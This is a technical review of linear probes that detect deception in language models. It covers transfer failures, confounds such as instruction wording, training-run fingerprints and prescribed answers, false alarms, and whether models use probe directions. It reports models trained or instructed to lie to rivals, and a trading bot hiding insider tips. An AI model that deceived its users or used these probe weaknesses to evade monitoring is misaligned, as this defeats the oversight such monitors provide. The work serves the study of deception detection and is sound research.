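The two kinds of deception need not point in opposite directions. The earlier table shows that the angle between them need only be slightly more than 90 degrees, about 107 in the example with an AUROC of 0.14.

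The reversal could also occur because deception makes activations longer in one dataset and shorter in another. A probe that points along the average activation gives longer activations higher scores. In the earlier example with a spread of 5% along the honest mean, this probe's AUROC is about 0.75 when deception makes activations 5% longer. If deception makes them 5% shorter in another dataset, the AUROC falls to about 0.23, although no activation has changed direction.

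To test this, a researcher could divide every activation by its norm, retrain the probe and repeat the transfer test. If the reversal remains, a difference in overall length can't explain it. None of these transfer studies includes that comparison. It would be especially useful for Gemma models because norms vary so much in Gemma-2-9B.

Chance alignment could also explain the transfer results. Al Zami and colleagues scored the denied-knowledge data with 1,000 random directions at layer 40, and 2.5% of them had AUROCs above 0.926. Reversing a random direction reverses its AUROC, so about as many should fall below 0.07. Many directions probably separate this data because most of the lies deny knowledge and most of the honest answers don't, so their wording differs greatly. Kumar doesn't compare the transfer results with random directions, so we can't tell how unusual an AUROC of 0.147 is.

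### Changes of style and training on varied data

Kumar's probes also failed when the kind of deception stayed the same but the style changed. In the system prompt, Kumar again told the model to give an honest or a false answer, but added a style instruction such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." Across eight styles, the average AUROC of the D-RepE probes was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

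For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for 4B and 0.983 for 27B. This suggests that one direction can detect instructed lies across many styles, and that training on a single neutral style often fails to find it.

However, the extra training data explain less of the recovery than Kumar suggests. The second experiment on the 27B model used layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without any extra styles already had an average AUROC of 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27, a difference Kumar attributes to the choice of layer. Adding varied data then raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983.

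### Could the shared signal be entropy?

If deception did share a direction, it might be because lying makes the model less certain what to write next. A factual question has one correct answer and many false ones, so a lying model could spread its probability over more words. The usual measure of this spread is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and with natural logarithms it is about 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely. According to Kumar, Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) found higher entropy when models lied, which raised the possibility that deception probes were detecting entropy.

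Kumar tested whether probe scores correlate with entropy on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. He measured entropy with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to get a probability for every token. The strongest correlation was 0.454 in absolute value, and the sign varied between datasets. Removing the part of the activations that correlated with entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. Deceptive answers didn't consistently have higher entropy than honest ones, and in the 27B model they had lower entropy on two of the three datasets.

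This is good evidence against entropy as Kumar measured it. But in eight of the 12 combinations, the average entropy was above 10, equivalent to an even spread over at least a thousand tokens, so the logit lens probably did not accurately show the model's actual predictions at those layers. Kumar also measured entropy at the end of the response, but uncertainty about which lie to tell should be greatest just before the model names the false answer.

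The entropy test doesn't rule out a difference in norm. The logit lens normally includes the model's final normalisation, which removes differences in norm. Two activations with the same direction therefore have practically the same entropy, even if one has twice the norm of the other.

### Lies that fail

In D-RepE, 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive answers contained the correct answer, depending on the model. For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar compared these failed lies with successful ones and found no meaningful difference in how well the probe detected them:

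| Model | Successful lies | Failed lies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The sorting was rough because it only checked whether the expected answer appeared word for word. For example, it counted "World War II" as a successful lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But errors like this are unlikely to explain such similar scores. The probe apparently responds to the instruction to lie, or to the model's attempt to follow it, whether or not the answer is false.

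Whether a lie succeeds may have its own direction, separate from the one for lying. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares honest answers, successful lies and failed lies about the same statements. Along the direction that separates honest answers from lies, failed lies follow the same path through the layers as successful ones. Along a second direction, which separates successful from failed lies, failed lies follow the same path as honest answers. A classifier using the positions along three such directions across the layers identified the type of answer in 90% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

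This would explain Kumar's equal scores, because a probe can learn to separate honest from deceptive instructions without using the second direction. It also means that labels distinguishing more than two outcomes can reveal more than one direction of difference within a single kind of instructed lie.

### Persona and knowledge directions

To lie about its knowledge, a model must have the answer and present itself as not having it. Al Zami and colleagues built a separate direction for each of these two parts, without using any examples labelled as lies.

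To find the persona direction, the researchers had a model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then subtracted the average activation for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. They used an earlier set of characters and added some who feign ignorance, along with honest counterparts.

To find the knowledge direction, the researchers had the AI assistant Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same scripted denial, for example "I do not know the answer." The direction is the average activation after answerable questions minus the average after unanswerable ones. Since the replies are identical, their words can't produce the difference, although the questions still differ.

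The persona direction transferred well on Llama-3.3-70B. At layer 40, its AUROC was above 0.9 on four of the five test sets and 0.71 on the other. Ordinary probes trained on one dataset averaged only 0.73 on the others. The persona direction also beat these probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but it failed on Qwen, with an average AUROC of 0.44. Getting Qwen to stay in character more often didn't fix this.

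A harder test used only lies and honest denials with the same wording. This table gives the AUROC at each model's middle layer, along with the level that only 2.5% of random directions exceed:

| Model | Persona | Knowledge | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

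With the wording fixed, the persona direction does no better, or barely better, than the best random directions. The knowledge direction does better on Llama and Mistral and slightly better on Qwen. The Gemma result is inconclusive because it rests on only 34 lies, and only the opening sentence was kept the same.

This suggests that what a model knows and how it presents itself are at least partly separate in the activations. The evidence for a knowledge direction is limited, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. The direction could reflect a difference between those questions, such as their topic.

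Al Zami and colleagues also report that the denied-knowledge data contain at least two separating directions. Their evidence is that adding a persona score to the score from the dataset's own probe raised the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.978 at layer 40. But the sum of two linear scores is itself a linear score with a single direction, so the improvement shows only that the original probe hadn't found the best direction.

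### Can one probe cover several kinds of deception?

Mathematically, a single probe can detect kinds of deception that lie along quite different directions, and there is some evidence that such probes exist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for five types of truth, including factual, logical and ethical truth, and for several types of lying. Many probes transferred poorly from one type to another, but a probe trained on all the types together performed well. The paper explains this by proposing that models contain directions ranging from general ones to ones that work only for a particular type.

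Al Zami and colleagues found some support for this on Llama. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth gave an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for training on one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.5 between the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception, so these also seem to overlap.

The plain cosine can be a poor guide to transfer, however, because it ignores how activations vary. In Kumar's 4B model, the role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on D-RepE, while the D-RepE probe had only 0.512 on role-play. The angle between two directions is the same both ways, so it can't explain this difference by itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a cosine that takes the covariance of the activations into account:

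w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between tests.

Al Zami and colleagues point out that if the second probe is nearly perfect on the test data, its scores are almost the same as the labels. The correlation between the probes then mostly measures how well the first probe separates the test data, so we would expect it to predict transfer. On Llama, the weighted cosine accounted for 82% of the variation in transfer and the plain cosine for 19%, but the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels accounted for 93%.

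In practice, a general probe may be worse than a specialised one. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe raised average AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because they chose those probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, though, probes matched in advance to a known type of deception often beat the baseline.

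## Could the direction stand for something other than deception?

The direction could stand for something other than deception, because the norm tests can show that honest and deceptive activations point in different directions, but not why. The two sets usually also differ in the instruction the model received, the wording or topic of the text, or the model's training. Any of these differences could change the activations' direction without lengthening them, and a unit-normalised probe would detect that change as readily as it would detect deception.

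High accuracy doesn't show that a probe's direction stands for the concept it was trained on. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with an image-recognition network. For each concept, such as horses, they collected horse-free pictures that an ordinary probe mistook for horses, then trained a new probe to pick out pictures like those. Across 148 concepts, the new probes recognised the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, even though their training data contained no example of it. Ordinary probes averaged 81%. Most of an ordinary probe's success could therefore come from things that tend to appear alongside the concept, such as the fields and fences in pictures of horses.

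### Models trained to give wrong answers

Zolfaghari's study of dishonesty in five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters is a good test case because its probes are nearly perfect. The study compares two fine-tuned copies of each model, one trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on incorrect ones. This is trained error rather than strategic deception, since the training doesn't require a model to know the right answer and hide it, and Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the models do.

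A linear probe separated the activations of the two copies with an AUROC of 1.000 in four of the five models and 0.9997 in the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. The Fisher ratio rose with depth in all five and peaked at 767 in the last layer of Gemma-2-9B. The activations of the two copies therefore hardly overlap, but that could be because one copy is dishonest or because they are different copies.

Two details point to the second explanation. When the unmodified models processed the same correct and incorrect answers, the best probes reached AUROCs of only 0.72 to 0.84. The texts themselves account for that much of the separation, and the rest appears only when two different copies process them. Also, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was already perfect after the first of 32 layers, and a single layer can hardly compute whether an answer about a popular misconception is correct.

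At that first layer, the class means lie only 0.05 apart, while the average activation has a norm of about 31. (The norm comes from the steering test, which may have used slightly different copies.) The lengths of the two means can therefore differ by at most 0.05, or less than 0.2%. A difference in length that small could separate the classes only if the norms were almost constant. The classes therefore seem to be separated by direction, but the separation may have nothing to do with honesty.

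Zolfaghari also added random noise to the activations to test how robust the separation was. The first version of this test added noise only to the dishonest activations. With a standard deviation of 2 on every coordinate, the AUROC in the early layers fell to 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.67 for Pythia, but stayed at practically 1 for both Gemma models. Zolfaghari acknowledges that treating the classes differently is a flaw, and it would be a serious one for any test of magnitude. Noise of this size across Llama's 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 128, four times the average norm at layer 1, so the noise alone would make the dishonest activations far longer than the honest ones.

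In the second version, where both classes received noise, AUROCs fell to between 0.498 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.859 in Pythia, although layers whose class means were far apart relative to the noise stayed above 0.96. The AUROC depended on the size of this gap, not on the norm of the activations. The noise tests therefore measure how large the difference between the copies is, and a large difference would survive noise whatever its cause.

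### Every training run leaves a trace

To find out how much fine-tuning itself contributes, Zolfaghari trained two control copies of each model, A and B, on random data that didn't differ in honesty. A probe told A from B almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. (An early version of this control let near-identical activations into both the training and the test set. The figures below come from the corrected version.)

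| Model | Honest vs dishonest, best AUROC | A vs B, AUROC at layer 1 | Mean absolute cosine between the two directions | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9997 | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

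A probe can therefore reach an AUROC near 1 by detecting which copy of the model produced the activations. Zolfaghari argues that the honesty direction is still largely separate from this difference between copies, because the cosines in the fourth column are small.

As a baseline, the last column gives the average absolute cosine between two random directions in d dimensions, which is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.012 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The measured overlap is about three times the baseline in every model except Pythia, where it is at the baseline. The overlap is still small, since a cosine of 0.038 means the fingerprint direction accounts for about 0.1% of the honesty direction's squared length. The excess over the baseline may also mean little, because real activations vary much more along some axes than others, which makes unrelated directions overlap more than random ones do.

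The bigger problem is that we'd also expect a small cosine if the honesty direction only identified which training run a copy came from. Each training run changes the weights in its own way, so the trace that distinguishes A from B need not point in the same direction as the trace that distinguishes the honest copy from the dishonest one. Removing the A–B direction from the activations would then leave the other trace in place. When Zolfaghari removed the A–B direction, the honesty probe's loss rose by between 4% and 23%, which is a small change because the loss of a nearly perfect probe is already close to zero.

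A more informative control would be to train several honest copies and several dishonest ones, fit the probe on some of them, and test it on the others. A direction that only identifies particular copies would not work on new ones, but a direction for wrong answers should. The study has three pairs of Gemma-2-2B copies, made with different random seeds, but reports a separate probe for each pair.

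The same ambiguity affects the transfer results. When Zolfaghari applied the probes to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the AUROC stayed above 0.99 in four models and fell to 0.91 in Pythia. A general honesty direction could explain this transfer, but so could other differences between the two copies, because the same copies processed the new questions.

But rewording the original questions cut the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the phrasing of the training questions. That is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result, because exam questions differ from the training questions far more than paraphrases do. The amount of rewording also made little difference. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.587 after swapping individual words, 0.593 after restructuring the sentences and 0.579 after translating them into another language and back.

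The drop has another possible explanation. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings. If the probe came from one set of copies and the paraphrase activations from another, the drop would show that the direction doesn't carry over to retrained copies, as expected if it is a fingerprint. The study doesn't give enough detail to decide between the two explanations.

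Its steering test was inconclusive as well. Zolfaghari added multiples of the direction to the honest copy's activations and measured how often its answers were wrong. In Llama, the share of wrong answers was 55% at a strength of −2, 78% at −1, 53% with no steering, and 80% at both 1 and 2. With 60 answers per setting, effects in the other models were within the noise. Many of the steered texts Zolfaghari inspected had also degenerated into repeated words, so the scores mean little.

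### When two labels always agree

Fine-tuned copies are an unusual source of training data, but prompts can create a similar ambiguity. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied it in a simple game. The prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and then a user asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite:

| User | What the model should do | Truth | Prescribed answer |
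|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Report the flag | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | Report the flag | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | Report the opposite | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | Report the opposite | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, and then applies it to conversations with rivals. In the training data, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training the probe on either label is therefore the same computation, and even perfect accuracy on this data can't show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Dividing the activations by their norm wouldn't help, because the ambiguity is in the labels.

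With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that ranks the truth almost perfectly backwards therefore ranks the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Someone who saw only the probe's score on the truth might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

Jayabahu's remedy is to train on conversations with both allies and rivals, labelled with the truth, so that the two labels no longer agree. Each prompt also assigns new letters to the values 0 and 1, which keeps the probe from relying on a particular output letter. These are the AUROCs for the truth in the last layer, all measured on new conversations with rivals:

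| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The Mistral model didn't learn the game. It gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time, and its ally-trained probe still tracked the truth. So what a probe does on new data depends on the model and the training method as well as the labels.

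The last column shows that the truth was still linearly readable in all of these models. The column doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. The task is also easy because the prompt states the flag, so the probe may just read a retained copy of it.

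A harder version addresses this last point by making the model infer the flag from a comparison of two quantities under a stated rule. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, so direct copying from the prompt is unlikely in this version. However, in a smaller repeat of the experiment, the model gave rivals a false answer only about 55% of the time, and three attempts to train a model to deceive only rivals about an inferred flag all failed.

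Jayabahu also found that training a new probe for each prompt can misleadingly suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. Llama-3.1-8B was given fourteen versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Training a new probe for each version, on conversations with allies only, gave AUROCs for rivals from 0.080 to 1.000, while using one fixed probe for all fourteen gave 0.875 to 1.000. Two directions can therefore work equally well on honest conversations and give nearly opposite results on deceptive ones. On one version, the new probe and the fixed one were both perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

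### Do instruction-trained probes read intent?

The standard deception probe is trained on pairs that differ only in the instruction, so the labels for "the model intends to deceive" are identical to the labels for "the prompt contains the deceptive instruction".

Natarajan and colleagues favour the first reading. Across their 2,000 probes for Gemma-2-9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They argue that the probes must detect intent, because changing the instructions changes the type of deceptive intent, whereas changing the facts changes only the content.

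These percentages don't show that the probe detects intent rather than the instruction, though. A probe that responded only to the instruction's wording would also change when that wording changed. The facts would matter little under either reading, because every fact appears in both classes and so can't distinguish them.

Better evidence comes from seven control pairs of instructions on topics unrelated to deception, such as jokes or privacy. The scores of probes trained on these pairs clustered separately from those of the deception probes. A deception probe therefore doesn't respond to just any difference between two instructions. It could still respond to the idea of dishonesty in the prompt, whether or not the model is being deceptive.

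Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained for one of 16 types of deception works best on that type. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. However, the test examples came from prompts that told the model to engage in that type of deception, though in different words. The result shows that the probes don't depend on the exact wording of an instruction, but it is again compatible with both readings.

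To separate the readings, we need cases in which the model disobeys. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the instruction and the model's behaviour agree, when there are equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions:

agreement = ½ [(1 − share of lies under the honest instruction) + share of lies under the deceptive instruction]

If the model always obeys, the agreement is 100% and the two labels can't be told apart. On Kumar's factual questions, the agreement was about 80% to 86%, assuming that the honest instruction always produced a true answer. The disagreements are the failed lies described earlier, which the probe scored like successful lies.

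Two tests by Jayabahu suggest that the direction stands for the instruction the model was given. In the first, the model's reply was a fixed text that didn't mention the flag, so there was no lie to detect. Probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when both the game rounds and the wordings were new. In the second, the model gave its own answers, and Jayabahu checked whether probes trained on the instructions could tell when the model, under the deceptive instruction, lied as told and when it told the truth anyway. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of both kinds of answer. The AUROCs for these were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probes didn't consistently rank lies above truths.

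This doesn't prove that the original probe for Llama-3.3-70B responds only to an instruction to deceive. It detected a trading bot's concealment of insider tips, though nobody had told the bot to lie. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede, as Jayabahu notes, that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario is related to deception. On current evidence, such probes are better described as detecting that deception is somehow involved than as detecting that the model is lying.

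### False alarms on fiction, code and honest answers

Probes do raise false alarms, as we would expect if they respond to something broader than lying. Natarajan and colleagues observed that the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They also cite a 2024 test of a similar detector for Mistral-7B, trained on contrasts between honest and dishonest statements. The detector caught lies the model told on request and answers the model made up to unanswerable questions. But it also fired when the model wrote stories or correct code, or solved simple arithmetic problems correctly.

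Small changes in the text could trigger the detector. It responded fairly weakly while the model wrote a program that prints "hello world", but more strongly when the program printed a less common phrase. It also reacted to the answer "No" to a question about liking dogs, but not to "Yes". The test indicated that the detector separates the recall of familiar facts from everything else. Adding fiction to the training data as an example of honesty stopped the false alarms on fiction, but not those on code and reasoning. The pattern also varied between models. A detector for Phi-3 raised few false alarms but missed the invented answers.

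A more worrying false alarm occurs when the model answers honestly in a situation that calls for a lie. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to state outright falsehoods classified it as honest.

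Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may classify true answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. If so, the probe tracks whether the model gives the expected answer, much like the ally-trained probes in the access-flag game. This could explain its AUROC of 0.374 on the earlier benchmark, which contains many role-based lies. A probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 on the same benchmark. Jayabahu cautions that the game doesn't establish the cause of the default probe's result.

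### Truth against compliance, likelihood and belief

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception on data that separate truth from things that usually go with it:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually assign true answers a higher probability than false ones. Here, the prompt contains a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more likely.
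- **Compliance.** A model that lies usually breaks its training to be honest. Here, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", violates the instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as a wrong multiplication result, but doesn't have to express it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data, so the failures come mostly from the researchers' choice of examples.

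The study also controls directly for the instruction. Three models answered questions once as a normal assistant and once as a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone predicts perfectly which answers are false, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt and using nothing from the answers. von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same flat-earther prompt, so that only the answer differed. Many of the probes failed in this setting.

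A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, did best overall and passed all three tests. This result supports Jayabahu's remedy on a more varied set of tasks. But the probe detects falsehood rather than deception, because von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even if it fits a character the model is openly playing. A user who asks the model to play a flat-earther isn't necessarily deceived when it says the Earth is flat.

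### Which control answers which confound?

A separate control is available for each alternative explanation:

| What the direction might track | Control | Result if it tracks deception |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Train several copies on each kind of data and test the probe on copies it hasn't seen | AUROC stays high |
| The words of the prompt | Place honest and deceptive answers after the same prompt | AUROC stays high |
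| The instruction to lie | Compare lies with truthful answers under the same deceptive instruction | Lies score higher |
| The prescribed answer | Include cases in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ | Score follows the lie and not the prescribed answer |
| Likelihood or compliance | Make the false answer more likely, or the only one that follows the format | Deceptive answers still score higher |
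| Topic, style or type of task | Reword the questions, and add fiction, code and negated statements | Few false alarms |

Controls for surface features of the text are easy to run, and studies often include them. In Zolfaghari's data, for example, answer length gave an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.52, and vocabulary variety gave 0.58 to 0.59. These scores are far too low to explain a perfect probe, but the controls can't show whether the probe is detecting a trace of the training run.

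Comparing obedient and disobedient answers needs the most planning, because it only works if the model sometimes disobeys. If the model follows a deceptive instruction 95% of the time, a researcher needs about 500 examples to get 25 disobedient ones. If it always obeys, the researcher has to weaken the instruction or use a model that follows it less reliably.

A norm-only probe and a unit-normalised probe should run only on data that already pass these controls. On Zolfaghari's data, for example, they might show very clearly that the two classes differ in direction, but the classes are just two copies of a model with different training runs, so the difference could come from training rather than deception.

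## Does the model use the direction that the probe finds?

The model sometimes uses the direction that a probe finds, but the probe's accuracy can't show this. A probe can be accurate by detecting any difference between honest and deceptive activations, and the model's later layers may not use that difference. In the most detailed test on deception so far, pushing Llama-3.1-70B's activations along a deception direction made it fabricate answers far more often, while random pushes had almost no effect. However, that direction was the difference between two class averages, not a trained probe's weight vector, which can point in a very different direction.

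To find out whether information in a model's activations affects its output, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs. Suppose one coordinate records whether the prompt contains the word "deceptive", and no later layer uses it. A probe could use that coordinate to separate honest from deceptive instructions perfectly, but changing it would hardly affect what the model writes.

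Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a gap of this kind in reasoning tasks. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solve questions step by step and saved the activation at each token. They then inserted each saved activation into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question without showing any steps, and recorded whether the answer was now correct. A linear probe predicted which insertions would work, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen over 25 tasks.

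For each question, they also built a direction from the average activation that worked minus half the average that failed. Turning the last prompt activation to point along this direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. But when they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46% for Llama and fell to 50% for Qwen. A probe could therefore read a difference that many questions share, but pushing along a shared direction didn't help the model. (The averaged direction isn't the probe's own, so this isn't a direct test of the probe.)

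### A longer activation looks the same to the next block

Length is a good example of information that is easy for a probe to read and hard for the model to use. As a formula, the RMSNorm step before each block is

N(h) = g ⊙ h / √(|h|²/d + ε)

where d is the number of coordinates, g holds the learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If h becomes c times as long, the numerator and the square root both grow by a factor of c, apart from ε. The block therefore receives practically the same input and computes the same output, f. The residual stream then contains

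ch + f = c(h + f/c)

The next normalisation removes the factor c in front and leaves h + f/c, so the block's addition counts only 1/c as much as it would without the rescaling.

For example, suppose that an activation has length 100 and the block adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle to it, which turns the activation by 5.7 degrees. If deception had first made the activation 5% longer, as in case A of the earlier example, the same vector would turn it by 5.4 degrees. A linear probe separates the classes in case A almost perfectly, but the difference in length has no effect on what the next block computes, and it reaches the block after that as a difference of only 0.3 degrees. Later layers could in principle detect the length through such small differences, but this would be an awkward way for a model to store anything.

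The argument applies only to changes that lengthen the whole activation evenly. In the variant of case A, the activation's direction also changes slightly, and the next block receives that change.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested norm and direction separately, though on reasoning rather than deception. When they inserted an activation that pointed along a question's own direction, accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% whether its norm was half or four times the usual value. At a quarter of the usual norm, accuracy fell to 70% for Llama and 60% for Qwen, which fits the formula, since later additions then count four times as much. Direction made a much bigger difference. Turning the original activation a quarter of the way towards the target gave accuracies of 54% and 56%, while turning it all the way gave 85% and 86%. The weaker effect of norm agrees with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that raising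 the norm by 20% hardly changed their task scores. However, Mehrafarin and Konstas changed activations with at most three blocks still to come, whereas a change of norm at layer 22 of 80, where the standard deception probe reads, would affect how much 58 later layers count.

### The weight vector can point away from the mean difference

A probe may give weight to a coordinate only because it helps cancel noise, as in the earlier example of two coordinates with a shared random disturbance. There, deception raises the first coordinate by 5 and does not change the second, but the best weights are in the ratio 26 to −25, so the weight vector is 44 degrees from the mean difference.

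Steering along the probe's weight vector also changes a coordinate that deception does not affect. Moving an activation by 5 along that vector raises the informative coordinate by 3.6 and lowers the other by 3.5. The informative coordinate therefore moves less than intended, and the change in the other coordinate disturbs whatever the model uses it for.

A researcher can recover the mean difference by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, this gives exactly zero for the coordinate that deception does not change. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for 150 probes, and the results pointed in almost the same direction as the mean difference, with a median cosine of 0.99. Before the multiplication, the weight vectors had a median cosine with the mean difference of only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees.

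The probe weights were also less stable than the mean differences. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between these was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, yet their weight vectors can be about 35 degrees apart. The AUROC hardly changed from one fifth of the questions to the next. Quite different weight vectors can therefore classify about equally well, and we can't tell from the AUROC which of them, if any, the model uses.

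These probes standardise the coordinates and penalise large weights, as the usual deception probes do. So deception probes probably have the same problem, although the angles could be larger or smaller.

### Why a probe may favour directions the model ignores

*Pretty Linear Liars* explains how a probe can put most of its weight on directions that have no effect on the model. It studies linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Along each principal component, the best weight is

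weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the covariance is between the component and the quantity to predict, n is the number of examples, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. An unregularised probe has λ = 0.

Components that hardly vary cause the problem. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has a small covariance with the target by chance, and dividing this by the component's tiny variance can give a large weight. For example, with 8,000 examples and a target with standard deviation 1, a useful component with standard deviation 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a weight of 0.25. An irrelevant component with standard deviation 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, more than four times as much. With λ = 10,000, the useful component still has a weight of 0.19, while the irrelevant one drops to about 0.0001.

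The researchers tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the direction that a probe finds, using 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. They trained probes to predict the birth year from the activation at the end of the person's name. They then paired people and replaced the coordinate of one person's activation along the probe direction with the other's. If the model uses this direction, swapping in a value from someone born in the 1980s should move its predicted decade towards the 1980s. For comparison, they also trained a direction to make these swaps change the prediction as intended.

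| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Error after swap | Variance along direction | Angle to direction trained for swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Regularised probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained for swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unregularised probe predicts the birth year most accurately, but the error is 13.7 with or without a swap along its direction. The regularised probe predicts the year less accurately, but swapping along its direction cuts the error roughly in half. That direction has little overlap with the top principal component, which has about 6,700 times as much variance, so it isn't simply the direction of largest variance.

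Testing on new examples does not always catch a bad probe. It did for Llama, where the unregularised probe's reading error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, steering with the unregularised probe had almost no effect, even though the probe was about ten times as accurate as the regularised one on held-out data.

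In both models, the swaps or pushes worked best at an intermediate regularisation penalty and less well at higher ones. The researchers therefore suggest choosing the penalty based on how the swaps or pushes affect the model's output, rather than how well the probe classifies activations.

The study covers one language model and continuous quantities, while deception probes mostly use logistic regression on two classes. The regression's penalty should give some protection, but researchers usually choose it to improve detection. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, for instance, Kumar chose the penalty by AUROC and took the near-perfect scores as evidence that the signal doesn't depend on it. AUROC doesn't measure whether the probe's direction affects the model. Standardising may also weaken the protection, because it scales low-variance coordinates up to a variance of one before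 the penalty applies.

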